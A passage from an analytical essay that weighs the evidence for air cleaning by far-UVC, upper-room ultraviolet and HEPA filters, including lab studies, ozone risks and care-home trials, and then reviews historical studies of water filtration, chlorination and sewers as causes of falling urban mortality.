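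Converting this to eACH gives very different results depending on how well the air is assumed to mix. The room already had 36 air changes an hour, so perfect mixing would imply 14,800 eACH from the lamps. Allowing for poor mixing lowers the figure to 2,960 or 1,480, depending on the correction. Using the bench value of k, even 1,480 eACH would require an average light intensity of 170 microwatts per square centimeter, far more than anyone measured in the room. The Leeds result has the same problem, because 184 eACH would require about 42 microwatts per square centimeter and the measured averages were between 2 and 3.

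Buonanno and colleagues suggest that the bench apparatus underestimates k, perhaps because particles tumble more in a real room. They also say they are unsure how much ultraviolet light the virus received after the sampler caught it. If the lamps kept inactivating virus on the sampler, the test would overstate how much they cleaned the air. The 99.8% reduction is good evidence of a large effect, but I would not rely on the 1,480 eACH figure when designing a building.

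Much of this evidence comes from people with a financial interest in the technology. According to *Author Correction* by Buonanno, Welch and colleagues (2021), David Brenner, an author of the bench study and both room studies, holds a patent on using filtered 222-nanometer light against viruses, and Columbia has licensed ultraviolet technology to the lamp maker Ushio. These interests make tests by other groups more valuable, but they don't make the results wrong.

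For *Efficacy of an upper room ultraviolet-C (UV-C) technology* (2025), Memic, Cadnum and Donskey released a single burst of MS2, a virus that infects only bacteria, into a 49-cubic-meter room in Cleveland with six air changes an hour. After an hour, live virus had fallen by 3.1 logs with ventilation alone, 4.6 with a portable HEPA cleaner, 5.6 to 6.9 with upper-room ultraviolet and 6.6 to 6.8 with far-UVC. The two kinds of ultraviolet did not differ significantly. The HEPA cleaner fell well short of the reduction its rated airflow would achieve in a well-mixed room, but the researchers tested only one model. Unlike the single burst in this test, an infected person keeps adding virus to the air.

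### Skin and eyes

Proteins absorb far-UVC so strongly that the eye's tear layer and the skin's layer of dead cells block most of it, but microbes are small enough that the light passes through them. The lamps also emit a little light at longer, more harmful wavelengths, so they need filters.

Animal studies are encouraging. Lerner and colleagues describe a study in which hairless mice received 400 mJ/cm² of ultraviolet light a day, five days a week, for 66 weeks without developing obvious skin abnormalities or the DNA damage most closely associated with ultraviolet skin cancer. In a 15-week study, even mice bred to be about 10,000 times more prone to such cancers developed none, and their eyes showed no damage.

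There is much less evidence from people. The one long-term study followed six ophthalmologists who worked under far-UVC for an average of 6.7 hours a week for a year, and it found no harm. But if far-UVC harmed a quarter of people, there would still be an 18% chance that none of the six would be affected, and children in a classroom lit with far-UVC would spend far more than 6.7 hours a week under it.

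Some laboratory findings do suggest harm. Human retinal cells exposed to 222-nanometer light grew less well and showed signs of broken DNA, and hairless mice given about 25 mJ/cm² a day for eight weeks had minor skin damage. The retinal result is less worrying because the cells in the dish had no cornea to shield them. The skin result is harder to dismiss because the dose was close to the international limit. Lerner and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be fully confident that long exposure at high doses is safe. They currently prefer upper-room ultraviolet and portable air cleaners for rooms where people spend much of their day.

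Upper-room ultraviolet has a longer safety record, but its 254-nanometer light can burn skin and inflame eyes if it reaches people. These systems need a ceiling higher than 8 feet, careful installation and enough air movement to carry microbes up into the beam.

### Ozone and what it reacts with

Light below 242 nanometers splits oxygen molecules, and the loose atoms combine with other oxygen molecules to form ozone, as Barber (2023) explains. Far-UVC lamps therefore produce ozone, which irritates the lungs, while 254-nanometer light does not split oxygen.

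Many people had considered the amount of ozone these lamps produce negligible. *Significant Production of Ozone from Germicidal UV Lights at 222 nm* (2023) reported that eight lamps from five manufacturers produced about ten times as much as earlier reports had suggested. One type added 22 parts per billion (ppb) an hour to a 21-cubic-meter chamber. In *Ozone Generation from a Germicidal Ultraviolet Lamp with Peak Emission*, Link, Shore and colleagues (2023) then used the lamp's output to predict the ozone in their own chamber to within 20%. Disagreement since then has mostly been about what happens in ordinary rooms.

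Both chambers had little or no fresh air, and neither had carpets or people to absorb ozone. At steady state, the ozone a lamp adds equals its production rate divided by the sum of the ventilation and surface loss rates. A lamp producing 10 ppb an hour would add 40 ppb to a sealed, inert chamber in four hours. With 1.3 air changes an hour and a surface loss rate of 2 per hour, it would add only about 3 ppb.

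Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, tested a carpeted conference room with 1.3 air changes an hour. They report that one lamp, the manufacturer's recommendation for the space, made no significant difference, while four stronger lamps raised ozone by 5 to 10 ppb. But their averages show a rise of nearly 3 ppb with the single lamp, relative to the lounge next door. The room had 3.4 ppb less ozone than the lounge with the lamp off and 0.6 ppb less with it on. Brenner is also an author of this study.

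A low ozone reading may also mean that the ozone has already reacted with something. *The Impact of UVC Light on Indoor Air Chemistry* (Carter, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) simulated a classroom with twenty children and a teacher, and found that ozone reacted with skin and other surfaces to form compounds such as nonanal, decanal and 4-oxopentanal. Scented cleaning products can also react with ozone to form fine particles. Standard laboratory tests use only one or two pure chemicals, but indoor air may contain hundreds, so researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, decided to run a test in a real room.

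Carter and colleagues call for a quantitative comparison of the infections that ultraviolet light prevents and the harm from the pollution it causes. The result probably depends on the light's intensity. Hosseini Narouei and colleagues recommend the weakest light that will disinfect the room, but a very contagious engineered pathogen might require the strongest light that people can tolerate. More ventilation or carbon filters would remove much of the pollution, at additional cost.

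### From chambers to furnished rooms

In the sealed Leeds chamber, a single lamp removed 93.7% of the bacteria even though it left parts of the chamber unlit, probably because the air, which was known to mix well, kept carrying bacteria into the light. A larger room may have corners where the air barely moves, and desks, shelves and people cast shadows. The Cleveland room contained medical equipment, but nothing large enough to obstruct the airflow, and the door stayed shut.

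In an occupied room, samplers should also measure the air that people breathe at close range. Eadie and colleagues sampled near the floor by the air outlet, at a spot that represented the chamber's average. But someone talking to an infected colleague across a table breathes air that has been exposed to the light for only a second or two. At the international limit in the worked example above, OC43 would receive a dose of about 0.002 mJ/cm² in two seconds, which would inactivate roughly 1% of it.

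Recent work has moved into hospitals and care homes, though much of it measures microbes on surfaces. *Ceiling-mounted far-UVC fixtures reduce the surface bioburden in occupied clinical areas* describes sampling chairs in a Danish waiting room, and *Efficacy of continuous UV-C222 exposure of Candida auris, methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus* reports tests on contaminated discs in empty patient rooms. In *Efficacy of a far ultraviolet-C light technology for decontamination of surfaces*, a 2026 study, sensors switched the lamps off when they detected a person. This may work for disinfecting surfaces, but it would not protect people sharing the air. In a care-home trial, *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, lamps stayed on around residents during the day, but bedroom lamps were turned off at night so their purple glow wouldn't disturb people.

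Chamber tests also use newly installed and checked equipment. In ordinary use, people turn noisy air cleaners down or move them to worse positions, and far-UVC bulbs need replacing more often than mercury ones. Portable cleaners have no cheap, convenient gauge of how clogged the filters are, so owners replace them on a schedule that may not match their condition. A waterworks measures its remaining chlorine every day, but a school would need a specialized light meter, and someone who knew how to use it, to check whether its far-UVC lamps were still strong enough.

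## Trials of air cleaning in occupied buildings

Trials that measure infections support air cleaning much less strongly than laboratory tests that measure microbes. Air cleaning has prevented most infections in experiments on animals that breathed only treated air. In buildings where people also met in untreated rooms, sat close together or went out, its effects have usually been small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

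### Schools, measles and buses

From 1937, William Wells and his colleagues put upper-room ultraviolet lamps in classrooms at schools in and around Philadelphia. When measles spread through the area in 1941, about 13% of the susceptible children in classrooms with the lamps caught it, compared with about 54% in classrooms without them. This is still the most striking result from any school, but Wells did not assign the classrooms at random. One child with measles can also infect much of a class within days, so each classroom counts as little more than a single observation.

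Follow-up studies were disappointing. In rural New York in the 1940s, measles spread more slowly through schools with ultraviolet lamps but eventually reached about as many children. Many pupils rode to school together on crowded buses without lamps. Britain's Medical Research Council tried lamps in schools in Southall, west London, and reported in 1954 that they had little effect on illness overall. The Southall children also met one another outside class. These results, along with the arrival of antibiotics and vaccines, helped push ultraviolet light out of use.

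The New York result fits what the transmission models predict for partial coverage against a very contagious disease, so the lamps may have worked well in class while spread on the buses kept the outbreak going. But the totals could have been much the same if the lamps had done little in class, so the follow-ups can't show how well the lamps worked in the rooms that had them.

More recent evidence from schools is mostly observational. A survey of 169 elementary schools in Georgia in late 2020 found 39% fewer Covid-19 cases in schools that had improved their ventilation. A study in Italy's Marche region found about three-quarters less transmission in classrooms with mechanical ventilation than in those relying on windows. Schools that spend money on ventilation may well differ in other ways, such as how strictly they keep sick children at home, and neither study could fully rule out that such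 differences contributed to the results.

### Guinea pigs on tuberculosis wards

In the late 1950s Richard Riley, working with Wells, piped the air from a six-room tuberculosis ward in a Baltimore veterans' hospital to a chamber of guinea pigs, which catch tuberculosis from very few bacteria. In the second part of the study, he divided the air between two chambers and shone ultraviolet light on the air going to one of them. Over about two years, dozens of animals in the untreated chamber became infected, while none of those breathing the irradiated air did.

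Riley's lamps were in a duct, where all the air had to pass close to them. Escombe and colleagues tested the harder case of upper-room lamps, on a ward in Lima for patients with both HIV and tuberculosis, and published the results in 2009. They turned the lamps on every other day, sending air from lamp-on days to one group of guinea pigs and air from lamp-off days to another. After 535 days, 35% of the guinea pigs that breathed untreated air were infected, compared with 9.5% of those that breathed treated air. A South African team used a similar design, with fans to mix the air, and reported in 2015 that the lamps prevented about 80% of infections.

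Alternating days makes this a strong comparison, because the same patients supply the air for both groups. These experiments are the best evidence that ultraviolet light works on microbes exhaled by sick people, and not only on those sprayed into a laboratory chamber. But the guinea pigs had no close contact with patients and no exposure elsewhere, so the share of transmission in treated places, f in the transmission formula, was 100%. The experiments also tested only tuberculosis, which spreads almost entirely through the air.

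### Ultraviolet light in South Australian care homes

Most of the recent trials took place in homes for older people, where respiratory infections are common and dangerous and residents seldom leave. For *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025), Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues divided each of four South Australian homes into two zones of about 44 beds each. They put commercial ultraviolet units in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms but not in bedrooms. The units ran in one zone for six weeks while those in the other stayed off. After a two-week break, the zones swapped. They repeated this cycle seven times between August 2021 and November 2023.

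In this crossover design, each zone is compared with itself, and its neighbor in the same building has the opposite treatment at the same time. A bad flu season or a new mask rule should therefore affect both conditions about equally. The homes recorded 248 infections with the units off and 227 with them on. Shoubridge and colleagues analyzed these infections in two ways.

| Analysis | Units off | Units on | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
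|---|---|---|---|
| Planned: infections per zone per cycle | 4.17 | 3.81 | 9% lower (23% lower to 9% higher) |
| Added later: infections per week, from the trend in the running total | 2.61 | 2.29 | 12% lower (4% to 21% lower) |

The two estimates are similar in size, but the one from the later analysis appears much more certain. In the planned analysis, the researchers compared the number of infections in each zone and cycle, adjusting for the number of residents, and the result was not statistically significant. In the later analysis, they fitted a line to each running total of weekly infections and found 0.32 fewer infections a week with the units on (p = 0.004).

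Shoubridge and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the random timing of infections and to variation between cycles, and argue that the long-term trend matters too. But each week's running total includes all the earlier weeks, so a chance outbreak in the control zones in week 40 widens the gap in week 41 and every week after. The researchers corrected for some of this dependence, but the result still looks far too precise. They estimated the control group's weekly rate to within 4% either way, although with only 248 infections, chance alone would leave it uncertain by about 12%.

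The lines also exaggerate the gap. A difference of 0.32 a week would be 35 infections over the 110 weeks, but the homes recorded only 21 fewer with the units on. This is probably because few infections occurred in the early months, which makes a straight line through the running total steeper than the true average. The researchers also chose this method after the trial had run much longer than planned. I would give the planned analysis nearly all the weight and treat this one as a hint.

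Even the planned analysis may understate the uncertainty. Its confidence interval is about as wide as it would be if all 475 infections had occurred independently, but respiratory infections occur in outbreaks, and the researchers had no way to link cases to one another. The results are compatible with the units having no effect or preventing a fifth of infections. They are evidence against the 50% reduction that the researchers designed the trial to detect.

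The design probably made the effect look smaller than it was, because residents and staff could walk freely between the zones. Someone who avoided infection in a treated dining room could not pass it on in the control zone, so that zone also benefited. Covid-19 restrictions prevented the researchers from taking their planned air samples, so nobody knows how much live virus the units removed.

*How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (Shoubridge and Rogers, 2026), a later article by two of the trial's authors, presents the result more favorably. It extrapolates to all of the roughly 250,000 Australians in long-term aged care and suggests that the technology could prevent 23,000 infections and 90 deaths a year. The article mentions that the primary result was not significant, but its extrapolation assumes that the reduction is real, which the trial did not establish.

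### Filters in English care homes

Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) reported the largest trial in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*. They randomized 95 English care homes, 48 to portable HEPA filters and 47 to their usual precautions. Four homes withdrew, leaving 47 in the filter group and 44 in the comparison group. Each home took part for one winter between 2021 and 2024. Each home in the filter group received up to five filters for its busiest communal rooms and up to sixteen for the bedrooms of residents who agreed to have one.

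Staff recorded daily symptoms for residents with bedroom filters and their counterparts in homes without filters, 1,158 people in all. Residents with filters averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, compared with 1.04 for those without. After adjustment, the rate was 8% lower with filters, with a confidence interval from 36% lower to 33% higher. Staff in homes with filters lost 20% fewer working days to illness, but this difference could also easily have been due to chance.

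Among about 1,900 other residents, who had filters only in communal rooms or not at all, infections did not differ detectably either. Residents of homes with filters spent 43% fewer days on antibiotics. Hay and colleagues dismiss this as a probable false positive, because they tested so many outcomes that a few would differ by chance. That seems right, since a real effect of that size should have shown up in infections too.

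#### Were the filters on?

According to the staff's daily reports, the bedroom filters were on for a median of 97% of days and the communal ones for 96%. CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* quotes Joseph Allen, an exposure scientist at Harvard, who points out that the trial counted filters as compliant if they were in use at only 20% of checks, so they might have been on for only a fifth of the time. That threshold is very low, but the median of 97% doesn't depend on it.

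CIDRAP News also presents "there was low intervention adherence" as an admission by the researchers. The paper lists low adherence as one of six possible explanations for the null result, followed immediately by staff reports that the filters were usually on and in the right place.

Better reasons for doubt are that a daily check can establish only that a filter was on at that moment, and that no researcher visited to confirm it. For *Implementation and acceptability of high efficiency particulate air filters*, Rees, Kipping and colleagues (2026) interviewed 57 staff, residents and relatives from the trial. Some described cleaners hitting a button by mistake and staff unplugging a filter to use the socket. One resident with dementia kept turning off the filter nearest him to save electricity. *Lessons learned from using high efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filtration units* (Rees, Brierley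 and colleagues, 2026), which reports further results from the same interviews, quotes a care worker who said that night staff regularly put the communal filters into sleep mode by wiping the touchscreen. A filter in sleep mode would still count as on in the daily check.

The filters probably ran most of the time, but slowly. To limit noise and drafts, the researchers chose settings that delivered 60 cubic meters of clean air an hour in bedrooms and 160 from each unit in communal areas. Hay and colleagues do not report room sizes, but a 30-cubic-meter bedroom would get 2 eACH, and a 100-cubic-meter lounge with one unit would get 1.6. Allen and Linsey Marr, an engineer at Virginia Tech, independently estimated one or two air changes an hour, compared with the five that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends.

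An extra 1.6 air changes an hour is low, but the first few air changes help most. If the lounge already had one air change an hour, adding 1.6 would cut the average dose by about 60% in well-mixed air. I doubt that slow fans explain the whole result unless the rooms were already well ventilated or much of the infection happened at close range.

The bedroom filters had less scope to help because nearly all the residents had single rooms, so each filter mostly cleaned air that only one person breathed. A filter might protect a resident from a visitor with a cold or a care worker, but care workers have to come close, where filtering the room's air helps less.

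Flawed record-keeping is a less likely explanation. Most of the staff Rees and colleagues interviewed filled in the symptom diary from handover notes instead of checking each resident, so they probably missed mild infections. If they missed the same share in both groups, the comparison would be less precise but not biased. Staff also knew whether their home had filters, and those who believed the filters worked might have recorded fewer infections, which would have made the filters look more effective.

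A smaller trial, also a crossover study of air purifiers in residential aged care, had given slightly more encouraging results in 2024. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La filtration de l'air en Ehpad peine à faire ses preuves*, the 104 residents who completed it had 37 infections during the period without filtration and 25 with it. But most of those who dropped out had died, so the comparison leaves out many of the frailest residents, and the benefit was no longer significant in the second phase, after winter had ended.

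Hunter and Brainard (2026), in *Air filters don’t stop you catching infectious respiratory diseases, landmark study indicates*, rightly point out that people rushed to install filters in schools and care homes when researchers had rarely tested whether they reduced infections. But their title goes too far, because Hay and colleagues acknowledge that their own interval includes reductions, such as 25%, that could matter to patients and budgets.

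### Far-UVC in care homes

*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* followed 635 residents of twelve Danish care homes from November 2024 to April 2025. Researchers put far-UVC lamps in the common rooms of one home and in both the common rooms and bedrooms of another, and left the other ten unchanged. They counted infections that led to hospital treatment.

| Homes | Residents | Infections per 10,000 resident-days | Difference after adjusting for age (95% confidence interval) |
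|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with no lamps | 470 | 86.2 | – |
| One with lamps in common rooms | 76 | 10.4 | 88% lower (66% to 96% lower) |
| One with lamps in common rooms and bedrooms | 89 | 59.1 | 31% lower (77% lower to 107% higher) |

The home with fewer lamps did far better than the home with more, the opposite of what one would expect if the lamps were responsible. Each lamp group had only one home, and the homes were not randomized, so the effect of anything unusual about a home could be mistaken for an effect of its lamps. The home with the 88% reduction had younger residents and cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other home with lamps cleaned them weekly. The count also included urinary tract infections, many of which come from a person's own bacteria and have little to do with the air.

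The Danish researchers acknowledge most of these problems and call the results preliminary. They registered the trial only in April 2026, a year after it ended, and at least one author is affiliated with UV Medico, which makes the lamps. The trial does show that a home can deliver a strong dose in occupied rooms. If the bench value of k for the coronavirus OC43 applies, the average light level in the common rooms would equal roughly 20 eACH, about ten times what the English filters probably provided.

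A trial in Nova Scotia has a much better design. According to its registry entry, *Far-UVC Light Devices in Long-term Care Facilities to Reduce Infections (UVCinLTCs)* (2021), the researchers planned to randomize "neighbourhoods" of 18 to 36 residents in two homes to far-UVC lamps or identical-looking dummy lamps. Residents, staff and the people assessing infections would not know which lamps were real, and nasal swabs would confirm infections. The main weakness is the trial's size, since about 200 residents would make only roughly six to eleven neighborhoods. Residents also spend only three or four hours a day in the treated areas.

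The Nova Scotia team expected to finish in April 2023. Millar's *UV light technology research explores infection control in LTC facilities* reports that the first phase is complete and that a second will add a third home and newer lamps. Kenneth Rockwood, the geriatrician in charge, told Millar that the first phase's success was "that we got it done". Research Nova Scotia (2023) put another $1.1 million into the work that June. No infection results from either phase seem to be public yet.

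*Efficacy of Ultraviolet Germicidal Irradiation (UVGI) devices* could be more informative because it is larger. This randomized crossover trial of upper-room ultraviolet units began in October 2024 in twelve nursing homes in central France. Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, *Efficacy of Ultraviolet Germicidal Irradiation Devices to Reduce Respiratory Infections*, lists mid-2026 as the date for final results, which don't seem to be available yet either.

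### How a trial can miss a real effect

A null result means that the trial did not detect a difference in infections, though the air may still have been much cleaner. Suppose that residents catch half of their infections in treated rooms, that 70% of those come from shared air rather than close contact, that the device prevents 60% of the infections it could affect, and that it is on 90% of the time. The device would then reduce all infections by about 19% (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9). These four numbers are assumptions rather than measurements, and none is especially pessimistic.

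Researchers designed both the South Australian and English trials to detect a 50% reduction. Detecting smaller effects requires much larger trials, especially when infections occur in outbreaks. If one visitor brings influenza into a home and twenty residents catch it, those twenty cases provide little more evidence about the filters than one case would. The English trial recorded 832 infections, but its confidence interval is as wide as if it had recorded about 115 independent ones.

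The table shows the estimated trial size needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The last column assumes that infections cluster as much as they did in the English trial.

| True reduction in infections | Infections needed if all were independent | Homes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 70 | about 50 |
| 25% | about 390 | about 300 |
| 20% | about 640 | about 500 |
| 10% | about 2,800 | about 2,200 |

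A trial of 91 homes would therefore probably miss a 20% reduction. A crossover trial needs fewer homes because it compares each home with itself, but four homes is still very few.

Small trials can also overstate an effect. Supporters who attribute the null results to too few homes should be just as wary of the Danish 88% figure, which comes from one home. A reduction of 10% or 20%, even if real, is far below what the more hopeful estimates for mass deployment assume. However, a care home with lamps only in its shared areas is a poor test of those estimates. The Danish home came much closer to full coverage, with lamps in its bedrooms as well as its common rooms, but one home in a trial without randomization is too little evidence to confirm or reject the estimates.

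### What would count against air cleaning

It is better to decide before a trial what result would count against air cleaning, because supporters could otherwise dismiss any negative result by saying that the dose was too low or that people caught the infection elsewhere. A convincing trial would use dummy devices and laboratory-confirmed infections, as the Nova Scotia researchers planned. It would clean the air in every shared room and measure the cleaning rate there, aiming for perhaps 6 eACH or more above the existing ventilation. It would also include enough homes to rule out a reduction in infections as small as 10%.

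If such a trial found no difference, with a confidence interval from 8% fewer infections to 8% more, it would be strong evidence that cleaning the air in shared rooms hardly reduces ordinary respiratory infections in care homes, most likely because most infections there happen at close range. The result would also weaken the case for using air cleaning against an engineered pathogen that spreads in the same way, though not necessarily against one that spreads like measles or tuberculosis. A null result in a well-run guinea pig experiment would weaken the case even more, because those animals can catch the disease only through the air.

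The trials so far don't meet these conditions, but the English one is still evidence that a care home shouldn't expect a large fall in infections if it buys quiet portable filters and changes nothing else. Hay and colleagues believe that residents would not have accepted more filters, or the noise and cold drafts of more powerful ones. If they are right, low airflow is a limitation of the product as well as of the trial, and a better-run trial of the same filters would have it too. Several of the staff whom Rees and colleagues interviewed wanted the filters' controls locked or the filters fixed to the wall, which would make them more passive but no quieter.

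## Natural experiments on water and milk treatment and deaths

The largest trial of air cleaning covered fewer than a hundred buildings. There is much more data on water treatment, because most large American cities began to filter or chlorinate their water between 1900 and 1940, while the Census Bureau was publishing each city's annual deaths by cause. Economists treat the differences in starting dates as a natural experiment, although the dates weren't random, and compare cities that adopted a measure early with cities that adopted it later or not at all.

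### What the method assumes

Suppose that one city starts filtering its water in 1908 and its death rate falls by 20% over the next three years. In another city, which still drinks raw river water, the death rate falls by 8%. If the second city shows what would have happened in the first without filters, filtration accounts for the other 12 percentage points. With a dozen or more cities and several decades of data, economists make all such comparisons at once in a regression. In simplified form it is

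ln(m) = βF + c + y

Here m is the death rate in one city in one year, and F is 1 if the city filtered its water that year and 0 if it didn't. The constant c differs between cities, since some are always unhealthier than others. The constant y differs between years, to allow for events that hit every city, such as the 1918 influenza pandemic. Real studies also adjust for the age, sex and race of the population and usually give each city its own trend. Because the equation uses logarithms, a β of −0.16 means filtration multiplied the death rate by exp(−0.16), or 0.85, a 15% cut.

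The method assumes that cities' death rates would have moved in parallel if nobody had installed filters. That would be false if cities bought filters during epidemics that were about to end anyway, or if reforming mayors introduced filters, sewers and milk inspectors together. Cutler and Miller (2004), in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, argue that city politics made the exact year of adoption nearly arbitrary. Philadelphia's council approved an experimental filter plant in 1892, during a cholera outbreak in Europe, and dropped it when the outbreak passed. Six years later, a junior councilman revealed attempts to bribe members to vote for a rival scheme. Most of the city got no filtered water until late in the next decade. Fear of disease clearly influenced the council in 1892, but after such a long delay it can have had little effect on the year filtration began.

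The regression can also underestimate the benefit of filtration if that benefit grows over time, as it seems to have done. It partly compares late adopters with cities that already have filters and are still improving.

### Clean water and the fall in deaths

Cutler and Miller (2005) used data on 13 cities from 1900 to 1936 to estimate that filtration cut typhoid deaths by 37%, infant deaths by 35% and all deaths by 15%. They detected no effect from chlorination alone. Total mortality in these cities fell by about 30% over the period, and they attributed 43% of that fall and 74% of the fall in infant mortality to clean water. They estimated the benefits at about $23 for every dollar spent.

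The 43% is surprising because so few people died of typhoid. Cutler and Miller estimate that the typhoid deaths prevented by clean water made up only about 2% of the total decline, and all waterborne diseases together about 8%. Clean water would therefore have had to prevent about four deaths from other causes for each waterborne death it prevented. They found fewer deaths from pneumonia, tuberculosis, meningitis and diphtheria after cities cleaned their water, but no significant change in deaths from cancer or diabetes. Two health officials, Hiram Mills in Massachusetts and J. J. Reincke in Hamburg, noticed something similar more than a century ago. Dirty water may weaken people so that other infections kill them, but a flaw in the data could also produce a ratio as large as four to one.

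### Copying errors and population estimates

Anderson, Charles and Rees (2018), in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, repeated the analysis with 25 cities over 1900 to 1940. They added sewage treatment, aqueducts and similar projects, limits on bacteria in milk, and rules that milk must come from cows tested for tuberculosis. They found that typhoid fell by nearly 40% after filtration, almost the same as Cutler and Miller's result, but their other results were much smaller. In the 2022 version, *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, filtration cut infant deaths by 11% to 12%, and none of the other measures seemed to contribute to the fall in mortality.

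Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019) traced the difference using data that Cutler and Miller had shared, and found that 79 of the 410 infant death counts were wrong. Most of the errors came from one mistake. For 1910 to 1917, the Census Bureau listed deaths in nine of the cities separately by race. Cutler and Miller averaged the two infant death counts, weighting them by each group's share of the population, instead of adding them. In a city with equal Black and white populations and 500 infant deaths in each, this gives 500 deaths instead of 1,000. Cutler and Miller's counts for Memphis and New Orleans were about half the true ones. Several cities had started filtering shortly before 1910, so this false dip probably looked like a benefit of filtration.

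In *Comment on “Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts”* (2020), Cutler and Miller accept these corrections and test several other choices about the data. The table gives their estimates of how much filtration cut deaths in the original 13 cities. Every row after the first uses corrected counts.

| Data | Cut in all deaths | Cut in infant deaths |
|---|---|---|
| As originally published | 15% | 35% |
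| Copying errors corrected | 12% | 12% |
| Anderson and colleagues' adoption dates, with part-years as fractions | 9% | 5% (not significant) |
| The same dates, with part-years as whole years | 14% | 14% |
| Cutler and Miller's dates, with populations interpolated between censuses | 8% | – |

The two teams now roughly agree that the effect on infants was small, but they disagree about how to interpret it. Cutler and Miller suggest that it is unsurprising because mothers breastfed their babies. Anderson and colleagues reply that most Chicago mothers did not rely on breast milk alone, and that babies commonly got a gruel made with water and cow's milk.

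For total mortality, Cutler and Miller now credit clean water with 38% of the decline instead of 43%. An arithmetic error accounts for two of the five points. They also tried all 8,192 combinations of the two teams' adoption dates for the 13 cities, and every estimate fell within the confidence interval of their own estimate. But that interval runs from a mortality cut of roughly 1% to one of 22%, so even very different estimates could fall within it.

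Most of the remaining dispute is about how to estimate city populations, which are needed to calculate death rates but were counted only once every ten years. For 1910 to 1917, the Census Bureau assumed that each city was still growing as it had between 1900 and 1910. Detroit grew much faster than that: the Bureau's method put its 1917 population at just over 600,000, but a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses puts it at over 800,000. Cutler and Miller use the Bureau's published death rates through 1917 and rates based on interpolated populations afterward. In their data, Detroit's death rate drops by almost a quarter in 1918, even though that was the year of the influenza pandemic.

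Anderson and colleagues have the better argument, because interpolation uses a census that the Bureau didn't yet have. Still, Cutler and Miller call the choice of method debatable, and neither method captures wartime migration. With interpolated populations and all 25 cities, Anderson and colleagues find that filtration cut total deaths by about 2%, which isn't statistically significant. They also point out that Cutler, working with Catillon and Getzen in 2018, found a reduction of only 4% in the original 13 cities after leaving out the separate city trends. The 38% estimate therefore depends on choices that other reasonable researchers, and later Cutler himself, made differently.

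### A target disease and total mortality

In 1900, the 25 cities had 1,840 deaths per 100,000 people, 39 of them from typhoid. By 1940, typhoid deaths had fallen 99%, to 0.44 per 100,000, and total deaths had fallen to 1,164. The fall in typhoid deaths was therefore only about 6% of the fall in total deaths. Water treatment's effect on typhoid explains less than that, because Anderson and colleagues estimate that typhoid deaths would have fallen to about 8 per 100,000 even without filters.

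A 40% cut in a disease that causes 2% of deaths lowers total mortality by 0.8%. Anderson and colleagues' estimate for total deaths has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, too wide to detect such a small change. The same 40% cut in a disease that caused half of all deaths would lower total mortality by 20%. Total mortality is therefore a poor guide to how well a passive defense would work against an engineered pathogen. The effect on the target disease is a much better guide, and both teams' estimates of filtration's effect on typhoid are large. City death records also can't show the value of protection against a disease that never arrived.

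Filtration seems to explain only a small part of the fall in infant deaths, even though contaminated water and milk were thought to be a major cause of them. The 25 cities had 383 infant deaths per 100,000 residents in 1900 and 80 in 1940. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the 1940 figure would have been 97 without filtration. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, and nobody has yet shown what. The usual candidates are better food, higher incomes and better housing, but economists have found no natural experiment that tests them well.

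### Chlorine's missing effect

Neither team found a benefit from chlorination, even though chlorine reliably kills the bacteria that cause typhoid. One explanation is that chlorination was so cheap that cities adopted it quickly, leaving few years in which to compare cities with and without it. If every city had started in the same year, the regression would have attributed the entire benefit to the year and none to chlorine. Many cities had also installed filters first, so the chlorine had fewer microbes left to kill. The economic historian Werner Troesken found that typhoid deaths in Washington, D.C., fell by 29% when its filter plant opened, and by 57% with filtration and chlorination combined. This suggests that chlorine added some benefit, though the evidence comes from only one city.

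City averages can also hide a benefit to one group. NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, a summary by Anderson, Charles and Rees, reports that chlorination cut Black infant mortality by 9% between 1906 and 1938 but had no observable effect on white infants. Among Black children under two, deaths from diarrhea fell by 17%. Filtration helped Black and white infants equally. If Black infants accounted for a tenth of a city's infant deaths, a 9% cut among them would lower the city's total by only 0.9%.

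Anderson and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Black children were more often malnourished, which made waterborne infections more dangerous to them, and their families may have lacked the means to boil or disinfect water at home. If the second reason is right, chlorinated water mainly helped families who couldn't protect themselves, which supports Haddon's case for passive measures.

### Sewers, summer diarrhea and milk

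The effect of clean water may also depend on other defenses. *Watersheds in Child Mortality* (Alsan and Goldin, 2015) studies Massachusetts towns from 1880 to 1920, when the state was building a shared sewer and water system around Boston. The law compelled towns near Boston Harbor to join the sewer system. Completion dates depended on terrain, distance from the outfalls and obstacles such as quicksand, so the timing is more convincingly arbitrary than in most such studies.

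Alsan and Goldin found that clean water or sewers alone did little to reduce deaths among young children. Together they accounted for about a third of the fall in deaths under age five and 48% of the fall in infant deaths. They did not affect deaths from tuberculosis or deaths among older children and adults, which is consistent with the benefit coming from blocking intestinal infections. Both measures were probably needed because microbes from feces reach the mouth by several routes, including water, hands, flies and food. Clean water without sewers leaves the other routes open, and sewers don't help much if the drinking water comes from a polluted river.

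These results don't contradict the smaller estimates for big cities. Nearly all of those cities already had sewers by the early 1900s, so Anderson and colleagues were measuring what filtration added to sewers. They also tested treating sewage before its release into rivers and lakes, which is different from building sewers.

The seasonal pattern of deaths also suggests that water was only one route of infection. In the early 1900s, diarrhea killed far more small children in summer than at other times of year. According to NBER, filtration cut diarrhea deaths among children under two by 15% outside the summer but had little effect from June through September. Contaminated food or contact between people probably caused most of the summer deaths, and better refrigeration may have helped end them.

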